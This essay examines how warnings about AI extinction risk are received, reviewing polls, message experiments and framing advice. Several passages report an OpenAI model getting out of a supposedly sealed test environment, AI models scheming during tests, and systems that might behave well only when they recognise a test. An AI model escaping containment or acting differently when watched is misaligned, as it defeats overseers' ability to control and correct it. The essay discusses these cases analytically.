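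Predictions of extinction have a further problem, because nobody survives to record a correct one. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 1% risk of extinction per century, and another 1,000 face a 20% risk. After ten centuries, about 904 of the safer planets and 107 of the more dangerous ones will still have inhabitants. Historians on all of them will find that every prophecy of extinction failed, so the failed prophecies give them no evidence beyond the fact that they survived. Survival may itself be some evidence of safety, since 89% of the surviving planets are the safer kind, though philosophers disagree about whether observers can reason from their own survival. Even if they can, surviving ten centuries is weak evidence about the risk from a technology that did not exist during them.

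This problem doesn't affect predictions of smaller catastrophes, which leave witnesses. Alexander lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as cases where prophecies of mass death came true. One reader relays the objection that nobody predicted these events early enough for the predictions to count.

Individual forecasters have track records too. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed forecast is a good reason to trust his other confident forecasts less, but Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

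Cautious warnings that don't come true count less against the people who gave them. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) describes a doctor who tells a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might not be safe, then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient takes each dose without harm, decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. If the doctor gave each of the first three doses a 10% chance of causing harm, the probability of three safe doses in a row was 0.9³, or 73%, so the patient had little reason to distrust the doctor. If the doctor gave each a 90% chance, the probability was 0.1%, and the patient was right to stop trusting the doctor's judgement. People who warn about AI are easier to assess if they give probabilities and dates.

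Philip Ball is right that insiders have made extravagant predictions about AI, but both the experts and the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated how quickly it would improve.

### The sceptics' best reply

A sceptic can answer that judging the argument is hard to separate from judging the person. Several steps in the case for AI existential risk call for a judgement about how likely something is, so nobody can check it as they would check a proof. If temperament affects those judgements, it also affects how sound the argument seems.

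Small differences at each step of an argument can produce a large difference at the end. Suppose the argument has five uncertain steps, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true. Someone inclined to expect trouble gives every step 90% and reaches 0.9⁵, or 59%. Someone inclined to expect things to work out gives every step 60% and reaches 8%. Neither has made an obvious mistake, and both would find it hard to explain why they chose 90% or 60%.

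Klement's article supports this reply. A mathematician may trust a long proof they have just finished partly because their proofs are usually right, and should trust it less if they realise they wrote it under great stress. Yudkowsky makes a related point in *The Genetic Fallacy*. We can't evaluate all the positions a chess computer searches, so we trust its move because we understand how the program works. A listener who can't evaluate an argument about AI directly may reasonably ask what process produced it. Intelligent people have often accepted arguments that an unprecedented disaster was coming and turned out to be wrong, so a sceptic has some reason to distrust the next such argument even without finding the flaw.

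This reply justifies less confidence in very high estimates, including one's own. But it applies to low estimates too, because people can also be calm for psychological reasons. In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd describes the philosopher Günther Anders's idea of a "Promethean gap" between what people can build and what they can imagine. People can know that a technology might kill everyone and still fail to take the possibility seriously. Shariatmadari notes that we have every incentive to disbelieve such arguments. Anyone who wants to correct for a bias towards panic has to show that it is stronger than the opposite bias, as Alexander observes, and nobody has shown this for AI.

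Evidence about what AI systems do is less open to this problem. Philip Ball discusses a model that got out of a supposedly sealed environment where OpenAI was testing it and reached the data platform Hugging Face. Coxon cited the incident when CNN asked how AI could lead to extinction. Ball replies, citing the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards, that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Even if all of that is true, the model still did something its makers did not intend, which is one step in the argument for AI risk. The incident does not establish another step, that a more capable system could keep people from switching it off.

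## What have experiments with AI risk messages found?

Reading about AI existential risk makes people rate that risk somewhat higher and does not seem to make them care less about the harm AI does now. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

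Each experiment randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that all three groups would read the same style of writing. The table shows how people who read about existential risks differed from those who read nothing. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

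| Rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI could cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31* |
| AI could cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

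Only one result in the table suggests that reading about existential risks distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In the second study, people who read about existential risks thought the immediate harms would have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In the third study, which was larger, the difference went the other way. These results also count against the idea of a finite pool of worry, at least for worries about the same technology.

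The effect on views of existential risk was modest. The rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale was about 6% of the scale's range, and the rise on the ten-point scale was about 3% of its range. People in every group still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential catastrophe.

These experiments measure what individuals think after reading a few headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they do not show whether talk of extinction affects research funding or regulators' priorities.

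### A sentence that most people agree with

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 American adults. After adjusting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

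Agreement varies widely by audience. When other pollsters used the same sentence, 70% of American voters agreed in July 2023, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. People can also agree without worrying much. Rethink Priorities estimated that, in their daily lives, 68% of Americans worried "only a little bit" at most about AI's negative effects.

Everyone in the poll saw the same sentence, so it was not an experiment. To measure the effect of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, the researchers would have had to show some people a version without it. Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, offers some indirect evidence. It asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the explanations of those who disagreed.

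| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| People will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Many of the people in the first row mentioned nuclear war or pandemics, so the comparison seems to have led some readers to rank the dangers and put AI last. These readers may still want governments to act on AI. Younger people gave the reason in the first row more often than older people (43% versus 28%), and climate change was a common example.

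Hardly anyone said the statement sounded like science fiction. This is weak evidence against the worry that listeners will hear one more doomsday story, because people don't always know why they reject a claim. Someone who wrote only that AI will not cause extinction may have been reacting to the word "extinction" rather than to anything about AI.

The answer format matters a lot. When the same poll asked Americans for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15%, and only 13% of them said zero. Two months earlier, when Rethink Priorities offered verbal options, an estimated 66% chose "not at all likely". Other differences between the questions may explain some of this gap, but many people who say 10% or 15% probably mean that they don't expect extinction.

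### Asking people before and after

The Existential Risk Observatory tested real news items. In its first study, 500 American and Dutch adults, 50 per survey, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. They then read an article or watched a video about the danger and answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it by about 5 points more than articles did.

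In a second study, in April 2023, Existential Risk Observatory researchers tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Average estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

Neither study had a control group. People who have just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can guess why the researcher is repeating the question, and some will give a higher number to be helpful. The studies' other main measure is even more open to this problem. Participants named the three most likely causes of extinction before and after, and the researchers counted their awareness as increased if they added AI or moved it up the list. By this measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants in the first study. But someone who found the video silly might still name AI because it was fresh in their mind. The measure also ignores participants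 who dropped AI or moved it down the list. If a message had no effect, but 20% of participants changed their ranking of AI at random, half of them upwards, the message would appear to have raised awareness in 10%.

The researchers suggest that items from trusted outlets work better. In the second study, an Economist video raised awareness in 52% of viewers and two Fox News items did so in about 30%, and fewer participants trusted Fox News. But with 50 people per item, the margin of error for a difference that size is about 19 points, and this comparison is between the best and worst items. The probability estimates also fit this explanation poorly. The largest increase (11 points) came from Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in Time magazine to shut down AI development, but another Time article produced one of the two smallest (4 points), so something other than the outlet must have mattered.

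These results are also becoming dated. Almost five times as many people now name AI unprompted as when the first study began, so fewer people would be hearing the idea for the first time from a video.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who attended a Harvard event in March 2026 where Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models absorb human values from their training text. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

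Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. They were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both figures. Most (61%) chose the same range of probabilities both times.

| How much they already knew about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
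|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from typical, as 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement before Soares spoke. We can therefore learn little from the event about how a sceptical audience would respond. There was no control group, one of the researchers was the speaker, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a talk they had just applauded. The last row is based on two people.

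Still, pressure to agree would not easily explain why newcomers changed their estimates so much more than people who knew the subject well. All the groups began with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not simply catching up with the others. More likely, people who had heard the argument before had already decided how much weight to give it.

Wilson reports a pilot study in which 79% of participants said they had become more concerned after reading about AI's catastrophic risks for about three minutes. But only 21% described themselves as "much more concerned", and asking people whether a text has made them more concerned encourages them to say yes.

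### Message tests from 2026

In a newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to read one of five texts about AI, and analysed responses from 815 of them. Four groups read neutral explanations of either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products, and only some versions described the technology in human terms. For example, one version said that nobody understands how language models "think", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. The fifth group, of 97 people, read a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI.

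Hou and colleagues found that the doomsday packet clearly changed opinions of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was 37 for confidence in safety testing, which fell. The evidence was inconclusive about whether the packet changed views on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

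The result for safety testing is less secure than the factor of 37 suggests. Hou and colleagues used different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and did not vary which set came first. If the second set attracted more pessimistic answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people read. Comparing the doomsday group with the neutral groups, who answered the same questions, would have removed this problem, but they tested only for changes within the doomsday group. This objection doesn't apply to the question about AI's effect on society, which was the same both times.

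Hou and colleagues found that human-sounding language made almost no difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including the one on loss of control. This is compatible with the experiments in which a more autonomous shopping tool or chatbot made people more suspicious of a plot, because those experiments changed what the system could do, whereas Hou and colleagues changed only the words for it. For communicators, claiming that a system acts on its own is probably riskier than using a verb like "thinks".

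Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, also randomly assigned each of 111 AI experts one of four readings: an explanation of the risk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Joy's essay is especially relevant here because it could show whether alarm about other technologies carries over to AI. But if the experts were divided equally, each group had only about 28 people. The margin of error for a difference between two groups would then be about half a standard deviation, so the survey could reliably detect only a very large effect.

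Another approach is to make a danger feel close, though researchers have tried it on subjects other than AI risk. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had people write a story with an AI system about how an event would affect their own lives. The event was a 14-month wait for a medical specialist after cuts to science funding in one experiment (1,007 people), and a cyberattack on satellites in another (894 people). Control groups read an expert's story about the same issue or used the system to write about something unrelated.

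| Effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Issue feels closer, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Issue feels closer, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| More support for action, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| More support for action, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

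Satellite security and science funding both came to feel much closer to people, but support for action rose strongly only for satellite security. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides people less, though they also used a more detailed measure of support in that experiment. For science funding, nearly all of the change in support came from people who knew little about the issue. That fits the Harvard result and suggests that a message about AI will have the most effect on people who haven't yet formed a view.

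The consultancy Engagious tested complete arguments for AI safety rules on groups of conservatives and liberals. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script, in July, supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the consultants replaced these citations with an account of the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face. Participants no longer dismissed the danger as implausible fearmongering, and many were horrified.

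This result is suggestive, but the second script also differed in other ways. It included an acknowledgment that the danger sounds like science fiction and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious did not assign people to scripts at random and gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so support for regulation is a poor sign that someone has accepted the argument about extinction.

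### Fear, and something to do about it

Climate researchers have studied for longer whether frightening messages backfire. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer argued that they do among people who believe in a just world, where people generally get what they deserve. A catastrophe that would kill innocent people contradicts that belief, and people may protect it by doubting the catastrophe. In the first experiment, students read an article about global warming that ended with either devastation or possible solutions. Strong believers in a just world became more sceptical after reading the bleak ending.

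The idea matters for AI because it predicts that the same warning could persuade one listener and make another more resistant. But the two experiments had only 97 and 45 participants. Even for a simple difference between two equal groups, the margins of error would be about ±0.4 and ±0.6 standard deviations. Detecting whether a message affects two kinds of people differently requires a much larger sample. The bleak article also lacked the solutions that the hopeful one offered, so readers may have been reacting to helplessness rather than fear.

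*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 brief interventions among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. The intervention that used frightening facts about climate change to provoke negative emotions had the largest effect on willingness to share information on social media, raising the proportion of people willing to do so by about 12 percentage points. None of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several made them do less. If AI is similar, a frightening message may spread widely without leading people to do anything that takes effort.

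Research on health warnings suggests that messages about AI risk should include something effective people can do. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling about 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. They worked better when they also told people about something effective they could do. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear reliably backfired, which counts against a general version of Feinberg and Willer's claim.

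Unlike a smoker, who can quit, an individual can't stop an AI company from training a dangerous system. The nearest equivalent to quitting is supporting a policy. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation with 1,200 American participants. Fear and the credibility of the message had the most influence on how risky AI seemed. Showing that regulation would be effective seemed to influence support for regulation even more than fear did.

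### Do people who expect every disaster respond differently?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned messages about AI existential risk and tested whether their effects depend on people's existing beliefs about catastrophes. The main studies collected very little data that could answer this question.

| Study | Comparison | Beliefs about other catastrophes or plots |
|---|---|---|
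| Hoes and Gilardi | Random groups, with or without headlines | Items on conspiracies and unrelated falsehoods, as outcomes |
| Rethink Priorities | None, since everyone saw the same statement | None reported |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Same people before and after | Three likeliest causes of extinction, before the message |
| Kestin and Soares | Same people before and after | None, only their estimate for AI |
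| Hou and colleagues | Random groups, but the doomsday group before and after | None reported |

The Observatory's list comes closest to a measure of prior catastrophe beliefs, but people could give only three answers, so it doesn't show how many dangers each person fears. At Harvard, people's initial estimates for AI did not predict who would change their minds. That is weak evidence that people who are already alarmed respond similarly to calmer people, but hardly anyone in that audience was a committed sceptic, and an initial estimate for AI does not measure general pessimism.

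Hoes and Gilardi's conspiracy item could be used to test whether reading about AI extinction makes people more receptive to conspiracy theories. Their article evaluates only the distraction hypothesis, but the data are public. Messages might also affect people high in conspiracy mentality differently, and testing that would require measuring conspiracy mentality before participants read a headline.

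Average effects can't settle the matter, because very different responses can produce the same average. In the third study, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity for existential harm by 0.25 points. Everyone might have moved by about that much. But suppose that 17% of participants dismiss every danger, like the respondents in YouGov's poll who feared none of the nine causes of extinction. If the headlines lowered their ratings by 0.5 points and raised everyone else's by 0.4, the average change would be

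0.83 × 0.4 − 0.17 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25.

The headlines would then have pushed the people who dismiss every danger further from everyone else, and the published result would look the same.

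## How can a warning about AI avoid sounding like one more doomsday story?

The best wording for a warning about AI depends on why the listener groups AI with other disasters. Someone who distrusts powerful people needs a different warning from someone who has heard too many false alarms. Most advice is inferred from research on health, climate change or newspaper stories, because few researchers have tested the wording of AI warnings.

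### One warning in two versions

This version of a short warning is as apocalyptic as possible:

> The clock is ticking. A few tech billionaires are summoning a godlike mind, and they know it will destroy us. Like nuclear war and the next plague, it is coming for us all. By 2030 it will be too late.

This version also warns of human extinction:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that do almost all intellectual work better than people. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. During a recent test, with the usual safeguards off, an OpenAI model got out of a supposedly sealed environment. A far more capable system with the wrong goals could stop us from correcting it. I think there is about a 10% chance this will lead to human extinction. Governments can reduce the risk by requiring companies to show they can control each system before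 they build a stronger one. If researchers learned to read a system's goals from its inner workings, and those goals kept matching what its makers intended, I would worry much less.

The 10% is a placeholder for the speaker's own estimate. The table explains each change.

| Apocalyptic version | Specific version | Reason for the change | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticking clock and destruction | A level account of how control could fail | Bad feeling spreads to unrelated dangers | On another subject |
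| Billionaires who know it will destroy us | A public aim and an incident anyone can look up | Distrustful listeners may hear a plot | On AI, but without random assignment |
| "Summoning a godlike mind" | "Build systems" | Religious imagery recalls the end times | No |
| Too late by 2030 | No date for the end | Fixed dates recall failed prophecies | No |
| "Coming for us all" | A rule that governments could adopt | Helpless people may stop listening | On health, and on support for AI regulation |
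| Certainty | A probability, and a discovery that would lower it | Listeners remember false alarms | No |
| A list with nuclear war and plague | AI alone | A list invites one answer to everything on it | No |

### A level tone and a mechanism

In Johnson and Tversky's experiments, a sad newspaper story raised readers' estimates of unrelated dangers. A warning that relies on mood may similarly win agreement that has little to do with AI. A warning that explains how AI could cause harm gives listeners a claim they can accept or dispute. For example, in a statement to US senators, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that humans have driven many other species to extinction without any hostility towards them, because our goals conflicted with their interests.

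An explanation like this also has no villain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meeting British parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent extinction by superintelligent AI. Some people assume a system must be conscious or evil to scheme against its makers, and García Martínez recommends correcting this before making the main argument. Alarming texts may encourage the mistake. Hou and colleagues found that people described a chatbot in more human terms after reading the "Doomsday" packet than before.

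A calm message will probably reach fewer people, since people were much more willing to share facts about climate change that frightened them. *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021) found that forecasts of climate catastrophe had a smaller online presence if they mentioned uncertainty. But alarm may not lead people to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour, they made no difference to how many people got vaccinated against tetanus.

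### Evidence that a distrustful listener can check

Accusing executives of hiding the truth might win over someone who already distrusts them, but it turns the argument into a conspiracy theory. If a writer quotes the executives' own warnings instead, some readers may dismiss them as marketing, as about a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll did.

When lawmakers raise this suspicion, García Martínez points to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do so. But a suspicious listener still has to trust those people. An experiment or a documented incident requires less trust, so García Martínez also shows lawmakers research in which AI models schemed during tests. Engagious had more success with conservatives after it replaced executives' warnings with the OpenAI incident,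 though it changed other parts of its script too.

A warning that cites evidence anyone can check should include the facts that weaken that evidence. The specific version mentions that the safeguards were off, because a listener who looked up the incident would find this out and might then doubt the rest of the warning. A warning is also better if it admits that many researchers think extinction is very unlikely. Rode and Fischbeck argue that when climate scientists try to appear unanimous, the danger seems more serious but the scientists become less credible.

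A warning about AI may unavoidably raise some suspicion, because the case for AI risk depends on autonomy. Zhao and colleagues' participants found conspiracies more plausible when a shopping tool or chatbot was described as more autonomous. A speaker could add that the danger doesn't require anyone to lie, but nobody has tested whether this helps.

### Imagery, dates and human choices

Calling AI a god or a demon makes it part of a story that some listeners already believe. Matthew Billet, who led the research on end-of-world beliefs, says in UBC Psychology's summary that beliefs about the Mark of the Beast, a sign of evil in the Book of Revelation, have undermined vaccination against COVID-19. Evidence about a vaccine's side effects is irrelevant to someone who sees the vaccine as the Mark. Evidence about how engineers could control AI might likewise mean little to someone who sees AI as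 a sign of the end.

A warning with a deadline can sound like prophecy. Counterpoint's *Who Knows the Day and the Hour?* (2019) compares religious date-setting with claims that only twelve years remained to deal with climate change. It notes that people made those claims months apart, so by September 2019 only eleven years should have been left. It also cites the climate scientist Hans Joachim Schellnhuber's prediction that it would be too late unless emissions began to fall during 2020. When such a date passes, listeners may decide that the warning was false or that acting is now pointless.

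But a warning without any dates is hard to check, which is a problem for listeners who remember false alarms. The solution is to put dates on steps that people can observe before any catastrophe. For example, a speaker could predict that researchers will still have no reliable way to verify an AI system's goals at the end of 2028. Suppose the speaker puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks this prediction has a 95% chance of coming true if AI is on course to cause extinction and a 50% chance if it isn't. If researchers do find a way, the risk falls to

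0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 1%.

If they don't, it rises to about 17%. Rode and Fischbeck observe that we only see apocalyptic forecasts fail, but we can see a prediction about an earlier step succeed. The speaker has to choose that step carefully. Good behaviour in safety tests would be weaker evidence than a way to read a system's goals, because a system that recognises a test might behave well only during it.

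A warning should also show how human choices can change the outcome. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses that agree on the value of telling people how to face a threat. *Reactions to threatening health messages* describes a meta-analysis in which threats had an effect only when people felt able to respond effectively. Threats seemed to backfire when people didn't feel able to, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger review by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable backfire.

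Some lawmakers told García Martínez that if governments can't even remove videos of suicides from the internet, they have no hope of managing something as powerful as AI. García Martínez answers that this is a reason to act before companies release a technology, because nobody can uninvent it afterwards. This answer is much more convincing if the speaker can name a rule that would work.

### Should AI appear in a list with nuclear war and pandemics?

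García Martínez begins briefings with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and hands over the list of signatories. An unknown adviser who simply claimed that AI could cause extinction would have to prove it, but lawmakers who see the signatures accept that the subject deserves a hearing. The comparison with two dangers that governments already take seriously may also help, though García Martínez attributes the effect mainly to the names.

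The list also makes it easy for listeners to respond to all three dangers in the same way. Someone who thinks people always exaggerate such dangers can dismiss AI along with the others, and someone who thinks humanity is doomed can treat AI as one more reason. About a third of Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll did not say they were concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons, so the comparison would probably do little to persuade them. Others may read the list as a ranking and put AI last, as some of Rethink Priorities' respondents seem to have done.

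Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can also suggest the wrong response. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes a speaker who finds AI scary, especially in military use, but rejects the comparison because it implies fatalism. A nuclear weapon also does nothing until someone uses it, whereas the main worry about advanced AI is that it might act on its own.

García Martínez uses another comparison that avoids these problems. Engineers have to show that a bridge can bear several times its expected load, and drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, so AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe. The listener doesn't have to imagine the end of the world, and the comparison leads directly to a policy. But it can make the danger seem no worse than a collapsed bridge. A speaker who uses it still needs to mention extinction, and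 in a short meeting the conversation may drift to bridges instead of AI.

The list therefore seems most useful for getting the attention of officials who already take nuclear war seriously. The speaker should then explain how AI is different. For the general public, a comparison with engineering is probably safer, but nobody has tested the two approaches against each other.

### Should a warning mention extinction at all?

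Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should lead with harm to jobs and children rather than with extinction. The paper comes mainly from the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI. It suggests that talk of extinction fails because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI.

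An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans aimed to find out which messages about AI would make people act, for example by signing a petition. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Jobs ranked first on average, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last, below even weapons of mass destruction, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents.

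This is useful evidence about what gets attention, but the method only ranks messages against one another, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a clumsy message about extinction could have lowered the average for that theme too. Judging a message is also different from acting on it. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

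The share of Americans who name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction has more than doubled since April 2024, so the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that there is no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk is now out of date. But they are right that few voters treat AI as a priority.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by everyday harms will also protect against catastrophe. Outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to independent audits and safety tests before release, which would help with more dangerous systems too. They accept that a campaign could instead achieve only age limits for chatbots. The benefit would have to come from the laws rather than from greater public concern about catastrophe, because experiments on political opinions suggest that an argument about jobs will mostly change people's minds about jobs.

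MIRI and ControlAI argue for stating the risk of extinction outright. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI says that it wants major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and that only the full message will motivate such a drastic step. On this view, campaigning about jobs or child safety distracts from the risk of extinction, because retraining workers or keeping children away from chatbots would not stop a company from losing control of a system in its own laboratory. MIRI adds that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public, and that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them.

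In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports and that the governor vetoed. One of its drafters thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken the bill for an attempt to protect established companies from competition, because annual reports seemed too small a request from people who expected everyone to die. Soares admits that the veto fits both views, and cites as better evidence the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about seven national security professionals whom the authors approached before publication, five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, so the praise comes from a selected group.

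About a third of the lawmakers whom García Martínez met for ControlAI signed a statement acknowledging the risk of extinction, although others had predicted that no lawmaker would accept such strong wording. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* counts more than 110 British lawmakers in its coalition. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, 11 members of Parliament from three parties, including some of ControlAI's signatories, sponsored an amendment that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The lawmakers who agreed to meet were probably more receptive than their colleagues, and nobody briefed a similar group about jobs for comparison.

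Both sides could be right about their own audiences. A lawmaker in a 45-minute briefing has time to follow an argument about loss of control, whereas someone deciding whether to sign a petition may read one sentence. The two approaches are compatible, since Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people care less about AI's immediate harms. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* recommends starting with shared values and speaking plainly, although the same organisation published the sentence about extinction. A speaker can begin with a listener's worry about their children and then explain that AI systems could become dangerous to everyone.

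### Three audiences

People who expect every disaster will often agree before they have heard the argument. Their agreement doesn't show that they have understood it, and frightening them further achieves little. It is better to ask them how they think AI would cause the harm, then explain how this risk differs from their other fears. They also need a proportionate response that they can support, because people who thought the end was near were more willing than others to accept extreme measures such as martial law.

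Vivid warnings may backfire with people who expect no disasters. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that the 11 interventions it tested had small effects, mostly limited to people who were not climate sceptics. One of them, a frightening message, lowered sceptics' support for climate policies. A speaker could instead start with ordinary safety standards and ask listeners to agree only that a 5% chance of losing control of a technology would justify precautions. It also helps to find out why they are confident. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. A specific claim like this is much easier to discuss than a general feeling that things will work out.

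People who think the end is in God's hands may still believe that human choices matter. Billet says that both religious and nonreligious participants agreed that people play an important role in the fate of humanity. A speaker can therefore talk about a duty to protect others from harm, whatever God has planned for the end, without disputing anyone's theology. Billet also advises finding out how a community interprets a threat instead of dismissing its beliefs as irrational. None of this advice has been tested with messages about AI.

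### What it costs, and where framing becomes misleading

About one in five of the people who feared AI in YouGov's 2023 poll also feared every other cause on the list, and a message designed to avoid sounding like a doomsday story could lose some of them. They made up 10% of all respondents, so if a calmer message lost half of them, it would lose 5% of the population. To make up for this, it would have to persuade about 9% of the 54% who were not concerned about AI.

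That seems achievable, but losing people who think the end is near may matter more than their number suggests. They may be especially willing to volunteer or protest, since they support drastic action more than others do. On the other hand, critics can more easily dismiss a movement's argument when its most visible members predict every kind of disaster. Nobody has measured either effect for AI.

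Framing means choosing which true features of a subject to put forward, and it is unavoidable because nobody can mention everything. It becomes misleading when it leaves listeners with a false belief about the danger, the evidence or what the speaker wants. For example, someone who cares about child safety can honestly campaign for a child safety law, but the campaign is misleading if they privately want the law as a step towards halting AI development and conceal this from the parents who sign the petition.

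In advice from the Seismic Foundation, Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid stories, such as a teenager's suicide after talking to a chatbot, can make such deaths seem more common than they are. They then recommend vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who follows this advice knows that some listeners will overestimate the danger. Giving the number of known cases along with the story would reduce this problem.

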